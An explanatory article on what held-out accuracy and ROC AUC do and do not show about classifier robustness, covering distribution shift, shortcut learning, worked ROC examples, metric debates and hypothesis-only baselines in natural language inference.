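# What in-distribution accuracy and ROC AUC say about robustness, and the out-of-distribution tests used instead

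## What a held-out test score measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, healthy or sick, cow or camel. In machine learning, developers build one by fitting a model to most of a set of labeled examples, rather than writing the rules by hand. They then test the model on the remaining, held-out examples. Its accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly. Another common score, the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

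Under fairly mild conditions, accuracy or ROC AUC on a held-out test set is a good estimate of how a classifier will perform on new data from the same source. People often cite a high score as evidence that a classifier is robust, but "robust" ordinarily means that it will keep working when the data change, which the score does not estimate.

### Training set, test set and expected error

*Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Potts, lists the steps of a standard evaluation. A single process produces a dataset, which the developers split into a training set and a test set with no examples in common. They build the system using only the training set. After all development is finished, they measure accuracy on the test set and report it as an estimate of how well the system generalizes.

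Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what justifies that last step. The test set gives an empirical error, an average over $n$ examples. The quantity of interest is the expected error, the average over everything the same process could produce:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i) \qquad\qquad R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

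Here $f$ is the model, $P$ is the distribution the data come from, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so accuracy is one minus the error. We can read the left-hand quantity as an estimate of the right-hand one if the model is independent of the test data, the test examples are independent draws from $P$, and there are enough of them.

It is easy to calculate how many test examples are enough. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its score on 10,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and a test set a hundred times larger cuts that to 0.02. The independence conditions are harder to verify. Researchers who reuse a test set for years let it influence their models, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can directly test the assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Still, where the conditions roughly hold, the method works without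 any theory of how the model reaches its answers.

### A recurring task: natural language inference

Much of the research on robustness uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed their crowd workers an example of each. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, meaning it might or might not be true.

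Two datasets recur:

- SNLI, the corpus that Bowman and colleagues built, has about 570,000 pairs, with photo captions as premises.
- MNLI (also MultiNLI) has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, five of which appear only in the development and test data.

### From one distribution to another

Data that come from the same source and by the same process as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Data from a different source or process are out-of-distribution (OOD), and may differ in the inputs, the labels, or the relationship between them. Expected error is defined only over the distribution $P$. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in Dive into Deep Learning, points out that estimating the error on another distribution $Q$ requires strong assumptions about how $P$ and $Q$ are related.

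*Dive into Deep Learning*'s chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which every picture of a cat or a dog stays the same but the two labels are swapped. A classifier that was right on 95% of the pictures is now right on 5%, and inspecting the new pictures could not reveal the problem, because they look the same as the old ones. The example is unrealistic, but it rules out any general guarantee about performance on a new distribution $Q$. Any confidence about $Q$ has to come from knowledge of the change. Freiesleben and Zezulka accordingly treat the step from one benchmark to others as a separate "extrapolation" inference, with its own conditions and evidence.

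The same textbook chapter describes a more realistic failure. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. A held-out test would have shown the same near-perfect accuracy, since its samples would also have come from sick older men and healthy students.

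In an early test on language, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) trained a model called ESIM, then close to the best available on SNLI, on the MNLI dataset (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). It scored 72.3% on the genres it had seen in training, 72.1% on new genres, and 60.7% on SNLI. SNLI is not the harder dataset, since the same architecture scored 86.7% on it when trained on SNLI. The labels did not obviously change meaning either, since *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) reports that annotators of the two datasets worked from very similar instructions. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on new genres but by nearly 12 on a new dataset, and neither result could be predicted from the score on familiar genres alone.

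### Kinds of change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a model trained on photos of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons of them.

Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the inputs within each label look the same as before. This alone can change accuracy considerably. A diagnostic model that correctly classifies 80% of sick people and 98% of healthy people has an accuracy of 89% when half the people are sick, and about 97.8% when 1% are. Under concept shift, the definition of the label itself changes, as the diagnostic criteria for mental illnesses have over time.

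Many of the failures in the robustness literature follow a change in the data that involves a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the resulting decision rule, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

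Whether a feature is "part of the task" is a judgement. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) surveyed how researchers make that judgement and found that very few papers relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to generalize, because a human would not use it, or because using it does harm. The metal token is spurious by all four criteria. Other features are less clear-cut, and careful people can disagree about whether a model that uses one has made a mistake.

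*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) describes each example by its label $y$ and an attribute $a$, such as colour or background. A shift can then change how common each attribute value is, $p(a)$, or how the label relates to the attribute, $p(y \mid a)$. Changes in $p(a)$ include the appearance of values that never occurred in training, such as a new hospital. When a shortcut changes, $p(y \mid a)$ changes. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) illustrates this with training data in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, and test data in which any shape can have any colour.

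A cow on a beach is still a cow, so the correct label for the whole picture has not changed, and the shift counts as covariate shift. But for a rule that depends only on the background, the labels have flipped. A model that uses such a rule can therefore face the textbook's absurd case of cats turning into dogs under ordinary conditions.

### What "robust" can mean

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a model as robust to a particular change if its score stays close enough to its old value when that change occurs. A claim that a model "is robust" is therefore incomplete unless it names the change. Four kinds of robustness claim are common, and they need different tests.

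A model may be robust to a new source of data, such as another hospital, genre or dataset. The natural measure of this is its accuracy on data from that source. A model may also be robust to edits that preserve meaning, such as blurring or slightly rotating an image, or paraphrasing a text. To measure this, one compares the model's answers before and after the edit.

Robustness to an adversary is a stricter requirement than robustness to random edits, because an adversary searches for inputs on which a particular model fails. Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as tests on model-specific worst-case data. A model can therefore have a high average score on randomly chosen edits and still fail on inputs that an attacker finds.

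The last sense of robustness is accuracy on the worst subgroup. Researchers compute accuracy separately for each subgroup, such as cows on grass or cows on sand, and report the lowest figure. A model can fail in this sense without any new data. If 5% of an ID test set consists of cows on sand and camels on grass, a model can get every one of them wrong and still score 95% overall.

### Two rules with the same score

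Suppose a dataset holds equal numbers of cow and camel photos. Rule A classifies photos by the animal's shape and gets 5% wrong, perhaps those where the animal is half hidden. Rule B labels any photo with a grass background a cow and any with a sand background a camel, which is correct for 95% of the photos. Both rules have an expected accuracy of 95%.

A larger in-distribution test does not help tell rules A and B apart by accuracy, because both scores converge on the same number as the test grows. The scores will differ a little by chance on 10,000 photos and by less on a million. If A's mistakes are unrelated to the background, the rules disagree on 9.5% of photos, but each is right on half of those, so their accuracies are equal.

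Now move to a region where the background points to the wrong animal in 95% of photos.

| Share of photos where the background fits the animal | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 95% |
| 50% (no link) | 95% | 50% |
| 5% (link reversed) | 95% | 5% |

B's accuracy is the share of photos that fit the pattern, so B would beat A in a place where 99% of photos fit it. A shortcut does harm where its link to the label weakens, and a test reveals that harm only if the link is also weaker in the test data.

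Geirhos and colleagues ran a version of this with a real network. In their training images, stars sat at the top right or bottom left, while moons were smaller and sat at the top left or bottom right. The images could therefore be classified by shape, location, or number of white pixels. A three-layer fully connected network did very well on new images of the same kind, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted category, because it had learned to classify by location. A test that varied only the size of the objects would have missed this, though it would have exposed a network that counted pixels.

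### Why training may favour the shortcut

Training can favour the shortcut partly because the shortcut can be more accurate. Suppose B's background is right on 96% of training photos and A's shape on 95%, with independent errors. With two such yes-or-no clues, the most accurate rule is to follow the background whenever they disagree, which means ignoring the shape. A training procedure that only minimises errors on these data should therefore learn to rely on the background alone.

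Which features a network learns also depends on how easy they are to learn. Geirhos and colleagues argue that standard training picks up any feature sufficient to separate the classes in the dataset, and that the easiest feature depends on the architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimiser. For example, a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut in the star-and-moon task, because its design makes absolute position hard to use. The usual classification loss drives little further learning once a network has found a simple predictor. More data of the same kind rarely removes the problem, because the new data usually contains the shortcut too.

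Neither account covers a case studied by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. Models rely on a shortcut, the background, even when the shape always determines the label and the shortcut does not. The researchers studied linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict the class from the sign of the total. Let the shortcut take the value +1 or −1, with weight $w_{sp}$, and agree with the label in most training examples (the majority) but not in the rest (the minority).

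They found two mechanisms. One is geometric. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that put every training example a set distance on the right side of the boundary. On images of handwritten digits, the researchers observed that fitting more examples takes larger weights. Fitting the whole dataset by the real feature alone is therefore expensive, while fitting only the small minority is cheap. The economical solution lets the shortcut handle the majority and uses the real feature for the exceptions. With $r$ for the size of the weights that the minority needs, divided by the size that the whole dataset needs, they proved that

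$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{sp}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1 .$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then shifts an example's total by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example at the required distance of 1. As the correlation disappears, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the weight to zero.

The other mechanism is statistical and arises because training stops after a finite time. Early on, all examples have about the same loss, and the first updates change the shortcut's weight in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of examples in which shortcut and label agree. At $p=0.95$ that change is large. Later updates counteract it, but they shrink as the fit improves, and the shortcut's influence relative to the real feature falls only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time. At that rate, training for a million steps instead of a thousand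 only halves the shortcut's relative influence.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which the majority and minority groups were matched copies of the same images. They then duplicated the majority until it outnumbered the minority ten to one, which doesn't change the geometry of the data. Networks trained on the imbalanced version still relied more on the shortcut than those trained on the balanced one, both for handwritten digits and for small colour photos. Their proofs cover only linear models on deliberately easy tasks, and they expect deep networks on real problems to fail in further ways.

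Later work suggests that whether a network ends up relying on shortcuts can depend on how it is trained. In the model from *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), shortcuts have an advantage early in training. Updates computed from the full training set then entrench them, while the noisier updates from small random batches favour the correct features. This result assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for different features.

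*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) also found mixed results in language-model agents that learn by reinforcement when to call a tool. The experimenters added a meaningless cue to factual training questions, where web search is useful. When the cue later appeared in maths problems, the agents made many more needless searches. The reverse experiment, with code-related cues in maths training, had a much smaller effect even though the imbalance in the training data was identical. The agents made almost no needless use of Python on one set of factual questions, and on another set such use rose only modestly, for one cue.

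## What ROC AUC adds to accuracy, and what it leaves out

Most classifiers produce a score, such as an estimated probability that an email is spam, and compare it with a threshold to decide yes or no. Moving the threshold can change the accuracy even though the model stays the same. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results at every threshold, and ROC AUC, the area under the curve, summarizes them in one number.

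### Building the curve from nine emails

Suppose a spam filter scores nine emails, four spam and five legitimate. At any threshold, its true positive rate is the share of the spam it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of the legitimate email it flags. The table lists the emails from highest score to lowest, with the rates that result if the filter flags that email and all those above it.

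| Score | Email | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | spam | 25% | 0% |
| 0.85 | spam | 50% | 0% |
| 0.80 | legitimate | 50% | 20% |
| 0.70 | spam | 75% | 20% |
| 0.60 | legitimate | 75% | 40% |
| 0.55 | legitimate | 75% | 60% |
| 0.40 | spam | 100% | 60% |
| 0.30 | legitimate | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | legitimate | 100% | 100% |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged spam email moves the curve up by a quarter, and each newly flagged legitimate email moves it right by a fifth. A perfect filter's curve would go straight up and then straight across. If the scores were unrelated to the label, the curve would stay near the diagonal. Each point on the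 curve is an operating point, meaning a threshold and the two rates it gives.

Every step to the right adds a vertical strip to the area under the curve. The strips are 0.2 wide, and their heights are the true positive rates reached so far:

$$0.2\times(0.5+0.75+0.75+1+1)=0.80$$

Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 20 ways to pick one spam email and one legitimate email. The top two spam emails each outscore all five legitimate ones, the third outscores four, and the last outscores two. So 16 of the 20 pairs are correctly ordered, or 0.80.

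The two calculations agree because they count the same thing. The height of a legitimate email's strip is the share of spam that outscores it, so adding up the strips adds up the correctly ordered pairs. If a spam email and a legitimate email have the same score, the curve moves diagonally and the area gains half a pair. With $s_+$ for the score of a random positive example and $s_-$ for that of a random negative one,

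$$\text{ROC AUC}=P(s_+>s_-)+\tfrac12P(s_+=s_-).$$

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists, many of whom were using ROC curves without a clear idea of what the area meant. In its example, a reader rated the CT scans of 109 patients, 51 with an abnormality and 58 without, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Matching each abnormal patient with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. The reader's ratings put 2,642 of them in the right order, with ties counted as half, so the area was 0.893. The equivalence holds for any distribution of scores.

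### The margin of error

An ROC AUC from a finite test set is an estimate, and its standard error depends on the number of positives and negatives separately. With $\theta$ for the true area, $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, Hanley and McNeil give

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_+\,n_-}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. For planning a study, they suggest the approximations $Q_1=\theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2=2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$, which, if anything, slightly overestimate the standard error.

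For an expected area of 0.85 and 40 examples of each class, $Q_1$ is 0.739, $Q_2$ is 0.781, and the standard error is 0.044. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.76 to 0.94, which covers both a mediocre classifier and a very good one. With 60 examples of each class, the standard error is still 0.036. The same formula gives a standard error of 0.16 for the nine emails.

When positives are rare, even a large test set can give an imprecise estimate of AUC. Keeping the 40 positives and raising the negatives from 40 to 10,000 only lowers the standard error from 0.044 to 0.038. Comparing two models takes even more data. Hanley and McNeil calculated that, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true areas of 0.825 and 0.90, each model needs its own 176 positives and 176 negatives. Testing both models on the same cases is more efficient because their errors are usually correlated,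 and a follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), shows how to account for that correlation.

Like the standard error of accuracy, this one covers only the luck of the draw from a single source.

### What it adds to accuracy

Accuracy depends on the chosen threshold. On the nine emails, the same model's scores give 56% accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and 78% at 0.65. ROC AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is 0.80 in both cases. This makes it useful for comparing models before anyone knows how they will be used.

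ROC AUC also exposes a model that has learned only which class is more common. In a credit card fraud dataset that *VAE-Inf* (2026) uses, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent. A model that gives every transaction the same low score, and so never reports fraud, is 99.83% accurate. Its ROC AUC is 0.5, because every fraudulent transaction ties with every legitimate one.

The expected ROC AUC also doesn't depend on class frequency. The true positive rate and false positive rate are each calculated within a single class, so adding ten copies of every legitimate email would not change the curve. Under pure label shift, the expected ROC AUC therefore stays the same, while accuracy can change by many percentage points.

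However, that stability holds only if the kinds of examples within each class stay similar. Suppose the test set gains five obviously harmless legitimate emails that all score below 0.10. They add 20 pairs, all in the right order, and ROC AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.90, although the filter ranks the original emails no better than before. Two published values are therefore comparable only if the negatives were about equally difficult to classify.

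### Scores that are not probabilities

Hanley and McNeil deliberately left out the real proportions of sick and healthy patients and the consequences of false positives and false negatives, so that they could separate a technique's ability to discriminate from the decisions people make with it. Anyone making those decisions needs to consider both the proportions and the consequences.

ROC AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a filter is well calibrated, about 90% of the emails it gives a probability of 0.9 are spam. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same. Dividing the nine scores by ten keeps the ROC AUC at 0.80 but lowers the highest score to 0.095, so a user who flags everything above 0.5 will catch no spam.

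Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) show how this can mislead in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They examined predictions of in-hospital death for intensive-care patients, using the public part of a larger dataset. ROC AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predicted probabilities were badly calibrated for the African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for the Caucasian ones. A doctor who treated the probabilities as risks would have been worse served in the group with the higher ROC AUC. The public sample was too small to support a conclusion about the two populations, and in the full dataset the model's quality was similar for both. The example still shows that a model can rank patients better in one group than in another but be worse calibrated there.

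Developers can often fix miscalibration by fitting a correction that adjusts the scores without changing their ranking, if they have enough labeled data from the place of use. A high ROC AUC is then evidence that the scores are worth correcting, but it doesn't show whether anyone has corrected them.

### Thresholds that nobody would use

ROC AUC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Few users would tolerate most of these false positive rates. For example, a spam filter that discards half of all legitimate email is useless, but false positive rates of 50% or more get half the weight in the average.

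If a spam filter's scores for legitimate email and for spam are both normally distributed with the same spread, and the average for spam is two standard deviations higher, the ROC AUC is 0.92. If the user can accept a false positive rate of only 1%, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for legitimate email, and the filter catches only 37% of the spam. More than half of the 0.92 comes from false positive rates above 50%, where nearly any reasonable classifier catches almost all the spam.

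A second filter can have a lower ROC AUC and still be the better choice. For example, its spam scores might be centred three standard deviations above the legitimate ones but spread twice as widely.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Spam caught at a 1% false positive rate | 37% | 63% |
| Spam caught at a 50% false positive rate | 98% | 93% |

The two curves cross at a false positive rate of about 16%. Filter 2 is better everywhere below that point, which is where anyone would run a spam filter, yet it has the lower ROC AUC. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that crossing curves are likely in practice because developers tend to compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites an earlier comparison in which a single classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

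The usual remedy is partial AUC, the area under the curve over a chosen range of false positive rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate there. Over false positive rates from 0 to 10%, this average is about 60% for Filter 1 and 73% for Filter 2, which correctly ranks Filter 2 higher for this job. But where curves cross, choosing a different range can reverse the ranking. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) adds that partial areas have never had a clear interpretation in terms of decisions and their costs. If a user already knows the highest acceptable false positive rate, the true positive rate at that rate is simpler to report and easier to understand.

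### Rare positives and precision

A third omission matters most when positives are rare. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are positive. With $\pi$ for the share of positives in the population (the prevalence),

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

If a medical test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and half of the people tested are sick, about 95% of its positive results are correct. If the same test is used to screen 10,000 people of whom 100, or 1%, are sick, it finds 90 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. Only 90 of the 585 positive results are then correct, or about 15%. Both rates are unchanged, so the test is still at the same point on the same ROC curve. For even half of the positive results in this screening to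 be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% with the true positive rate still at 90%.

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that ROC AUC does not reflect the absolute number of errors. When there are many negatives, a large number of false alarms raises the false positive rate only slightly.

A precision-recall curve shows the false alarms by plotting precision against the true positive rate, here called recall. The area under the curve is usually estimated by average precision, which is the mean of the precision values measured at each positive example going down the ranking. For the nine emails, the precision at the four spam emails is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, so average precision is 0.83. With ten copies of each legitimate email, the last two values fall to 3/13 and 4/34, and average precision drops to 0.59,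 while ROC AUC stays at 0.80.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many researchers conclude from examples like this that average precision is the better metric whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that conclusion. They rewrite both areas in terms of a threshold $t$ placed at the score of a randomly chosen positive:

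$$\text{ROC AUC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t[\text{FPR}(t)]$$

$$\text{area under precision-recall curve}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{share flagged at }t}\right]$$

For a given dataset, $\pi$ is constant, so the only difference that depends on the model is the division by the share flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so false positives near the top of the ranking count more.

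Among the nine emails, the filter makes two mistakes between neighbours in the ranking: a legitimate email at 0.80 sits just above spam at 0.70, and another at 0.55 sits just above spam at 0.40. Swapping either pair raises ROC AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. Average precision rises from 0.83 to 0.89 if the upper pair is swapped, but only to 0.85 if the lower pair is. McDermott and colleagues proved that, in general, correcting any such pair of neighbours raises ROC AUC by the same amount, while the area under the precision-recall curve rises more when the pair is higher in the ranking. The choice of metric therefore depends on which mistakes matter, and the rarity of the positive class is not enough to determine that.

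They also found that choosing models by precision-recall area can favor groups with more positives. Suppose a model is calibrated for the group with fewer positives. If positives in that group are rare enough, the single correction that most improves the precision-recall area almost certainly lies entirely within the other group. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, choosing models by this area improved the ranking mostly for the 5% group, and in one version the ranking for the 1% group got worse. Choosing by ROC AUC improved both groups together. The effect was milder on four real datasets. Results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, and the bias grew with the difference between the groups.

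McDermott and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for tasks such as picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where false alarms are costly and fairness between groups is not at issue. They recommend ROC AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for screening where a missed case is the worst outcome. The advice on screening is weaker than it sounds, because by their own reasoning a good screening metric would give extra weight to positives with low scores, and ROC AUC gives all positives the same weight.

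The broader claim is still common. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that made it, 167 of them without a citation. Among papers from 2026, *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* calls the precision-recall area particularly informative for imbalanced data, and *VAE-Inf* warns that abundant normal samples may dominate ROC AUC. That warning does not fit the definition of ROC AUC, since every positive is in the same number of pairs and duplicating all the negatives leaves the score unchanged.

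*Evaluating link prediction* (2025) makes a more specific case for precision-recall. It compares methods that predict which unobserved connections in a network exist. With ten negatives for every positive, ROC AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve often ranked the methods quite differently, and the study recommends the precision-recall area. We can't tell from the disagreement alone which ranking is right. But where users follow up only the strongest candidates, the recommendation is compatible with McDermott and colleagues' own exception for retrieval tasks.

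### Does ROC AUC use a different ruler for each classifier?

Hand had a more fundamental objection than crossing curves. Let $c$ be the cost of missing a positive, as a fraction of the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm. At threshold $t$ the average loss is proportional to

$$c\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}(t))+(1-c)(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t).$$

If $c$ is known, the user can choose the threshold with the smallest loss. If it is not, an evaluator can consider a range of plausible values, find the smallest loss for each, and take a weighted average. Hand showed that one particular choice of weights turns this average into

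$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{ROC AUC}),$$

so that ranking classifiers by ROC AUC is the same as ranking them by average loss. The weights in question are the classifier's own distribution of scores. Two classifiers with different score distributions are therefore compared under different assumptions about how bad it is to miss a positive.

Hand considers this nonsensical, because the relative cost of the two errors is set by the problem and cannot depend on the classifier. He likens it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and then comparing the numbers. His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default they are proportional to $c(1-c)$, which gives the most weight to cases where the two errors are about equally costly. He admits that this default is partly arbitrary. The H measure also depends on class frequencies, so it lacks one advantage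 of ROC AUC.

Two years later, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended the metric. Hand's derivation assumes that the user always picks the best threshold for the cost at hand. Suppose instead that the threshold falls at each data point in turn, so that the user is equally likely to flag any share of the cases. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, average accuracy is then

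$$\tfrac14+\tfrac12\,\text{ROC AUC}$$

for every classifier, whatever its score distribution. On this reading the ruler is the same for all.

Both results are correct, but they apply to different users. Hand's user knows how harmful each kind of error is and adjusts the threshold accordingly, while the user in the reply works to a quota that could be anything from nobody to everybody. Flores and colleagues point out that real quotas tend to be small, as when a clinic has only ten doses of a drug. The reply shows that ROC AUC is a consistent way to compare rankings, but ROC AUC still doesn't estimate the loss at the operating point someone will actually use.

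### An average over class frequencies

Flores and colleagues derived another interpretation, and it comes closest to a claim about robustness. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated on data with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Draw one of its scores, $t$, at random from such data, imagine a population in which the share of positives is $1-t$, and measure the model's accuracy there with the best threshold for that population. Then

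$$\text{ROC AUC}=\mathbb{E}_t\,[\text{accuracy when the share of positives is }1-t].$$

(The theorem as printed has an extra factor of one half, which cannot be right, because a perfect classifier would then score 0.5.)

Unlike accuracy at a single class frequency, ROC AUC therefore summarises performance across one kind of change, a change in how common the classes are. But this result assumes that the model is calibrated and that someone resets the threshold correctly for each new population. It also assumes pure label shift, so it doesn't cover new hospitals with different scanners. And the weight on each class frequency depends on the model's own scores, so the average can mostly reflect populations where the model will never be used, and different populations for different models.

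Flores and colleagues propose a score that averages performance over a range of prevalence chosen by the user. It uses a logarithmic scale, so if a disease affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 people, about half of the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. Unlike ROC AUC, the score penalises poor calibration within the range, and it can weight false positives and false negatives differently.

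### The two rules again

None of these refinements distinguishes the two rules for the cow and camel photos. Rule A uses the animal's shape and rule B uses the background, and each is right on 95% of photos from the training source. Suppose each errs equally often on cows and on camels. If "cow" is the positive class and the rules score "cow" as 1 and "camel" as 0, each rule's ROC curve has a single operating point between the corners, at a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate. Each rule puts 90.25% of cow-camel pairs in the right order and ties on 9.5%, so its ROC AUC is 0.95, counting ties as half. B's ROC AUC and accuracy both fall to 0.5 where the background no longer predicts the animal, and to 0.05 where the link reverses.

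Average precision, partial AUC, calibration and the H measure are no better at telling rules A and B apart on the original photos. All of them are calculated from the scores and the correct labels, and in the training distribution each combination of score and label is as common under A as under B. To distinguish the rules on those photos, an evaluator needs information about what the photos show.

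## Finding out how a high accuracy was earned

An evaluator who has only the original cow and camel photos can cover every animal with a grey square of fixed size and train a new classifier on what remains. If that classifier scores 95%, a 95% score on the intact photos is no evidence that a model recognises animals.

To run a partial-input baseline, researchers delete from both the training and test sets a part of the input that the task requires. They then train a new model from scratch on what remains and compare its score with the score from always guessing the most common label. The check needs no new data, so it is among the easiest to run. The result describes the dataset, and a model trained on the full input may or may not work the same way.

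### Inference without a premise

In NLI the obvious part to delete is the premise. In 2018 two groups independently found that a model given only the hypothesis does much better than guessing, even though nobody can tell whether a hypothesis such as "The pets are sitting on a couch" is entailed or contradicted without knowing the premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier whose only features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Given the hypothesis alone, it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MNLI, where guessing gets about 35%, it scored 53.9% on the genres in the training data and 52.3% on new genres. Predicting labels from the hypothesis alone worked almost as well on the new genres,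 presumably because crowd workers had written those hypotheses under the same instructions, so a test on new genres would not have exposed a model that relied on this shortcut.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. Its accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write the hypotheses.

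To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word $w$ occurs with each label $l$:

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

In their SNLI count, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". "Tall" and "birthday" were associated with neutral, and "instrument" and "Humans" with entailment. Crowd workers who write quickly reuse a few strategies. SNLI's photo captions mostly describe activities, so an easy way to contradict one is to say that the person is sleeping. Replacing a specific word like "guitar" with a general one like "instrument" is an easy way to write an entailment, and adding a reason or a purpose usually produces a neutral sentence.

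Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the sample sentences in the instructions. The sample entailment mentioned animals outdoors, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became markers of entailment. Purpose clauses, like "to catch a stick" in the neutral sample, became markers of neutral hypotheses. Length was also a cue, since 60% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI had seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral one had nine.

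These shortcuts are hard to remove by deleting examples, because each give-away word is fairly rare and so there are many to find. Also, if the developers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a shortcut to those labels instead.

### Scores on the hard remainder

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into Easy examples, which fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and Hard examples, which it had mislabeled. They retrained three leading models on the full input. The best, DIIN, had an accuracy of 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. Its accuracy on MNLI's familiar genres was 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the Easy part and 64.1% on the Hard part. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the shortcuts and that the field had overestimated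 its progress.

The gap supports that conclusion, but less strongly than it seems to. A model that used only fastText's cues, and used them as fastText does, would get every Hard example wrong, but DIIN got most of them right. Easy examples made up 67% of the SNLI test set and only about 72% of DIIN's correct answers. Some Hard examples may also be ambiguous or mislabeled, which would lower any model's score.

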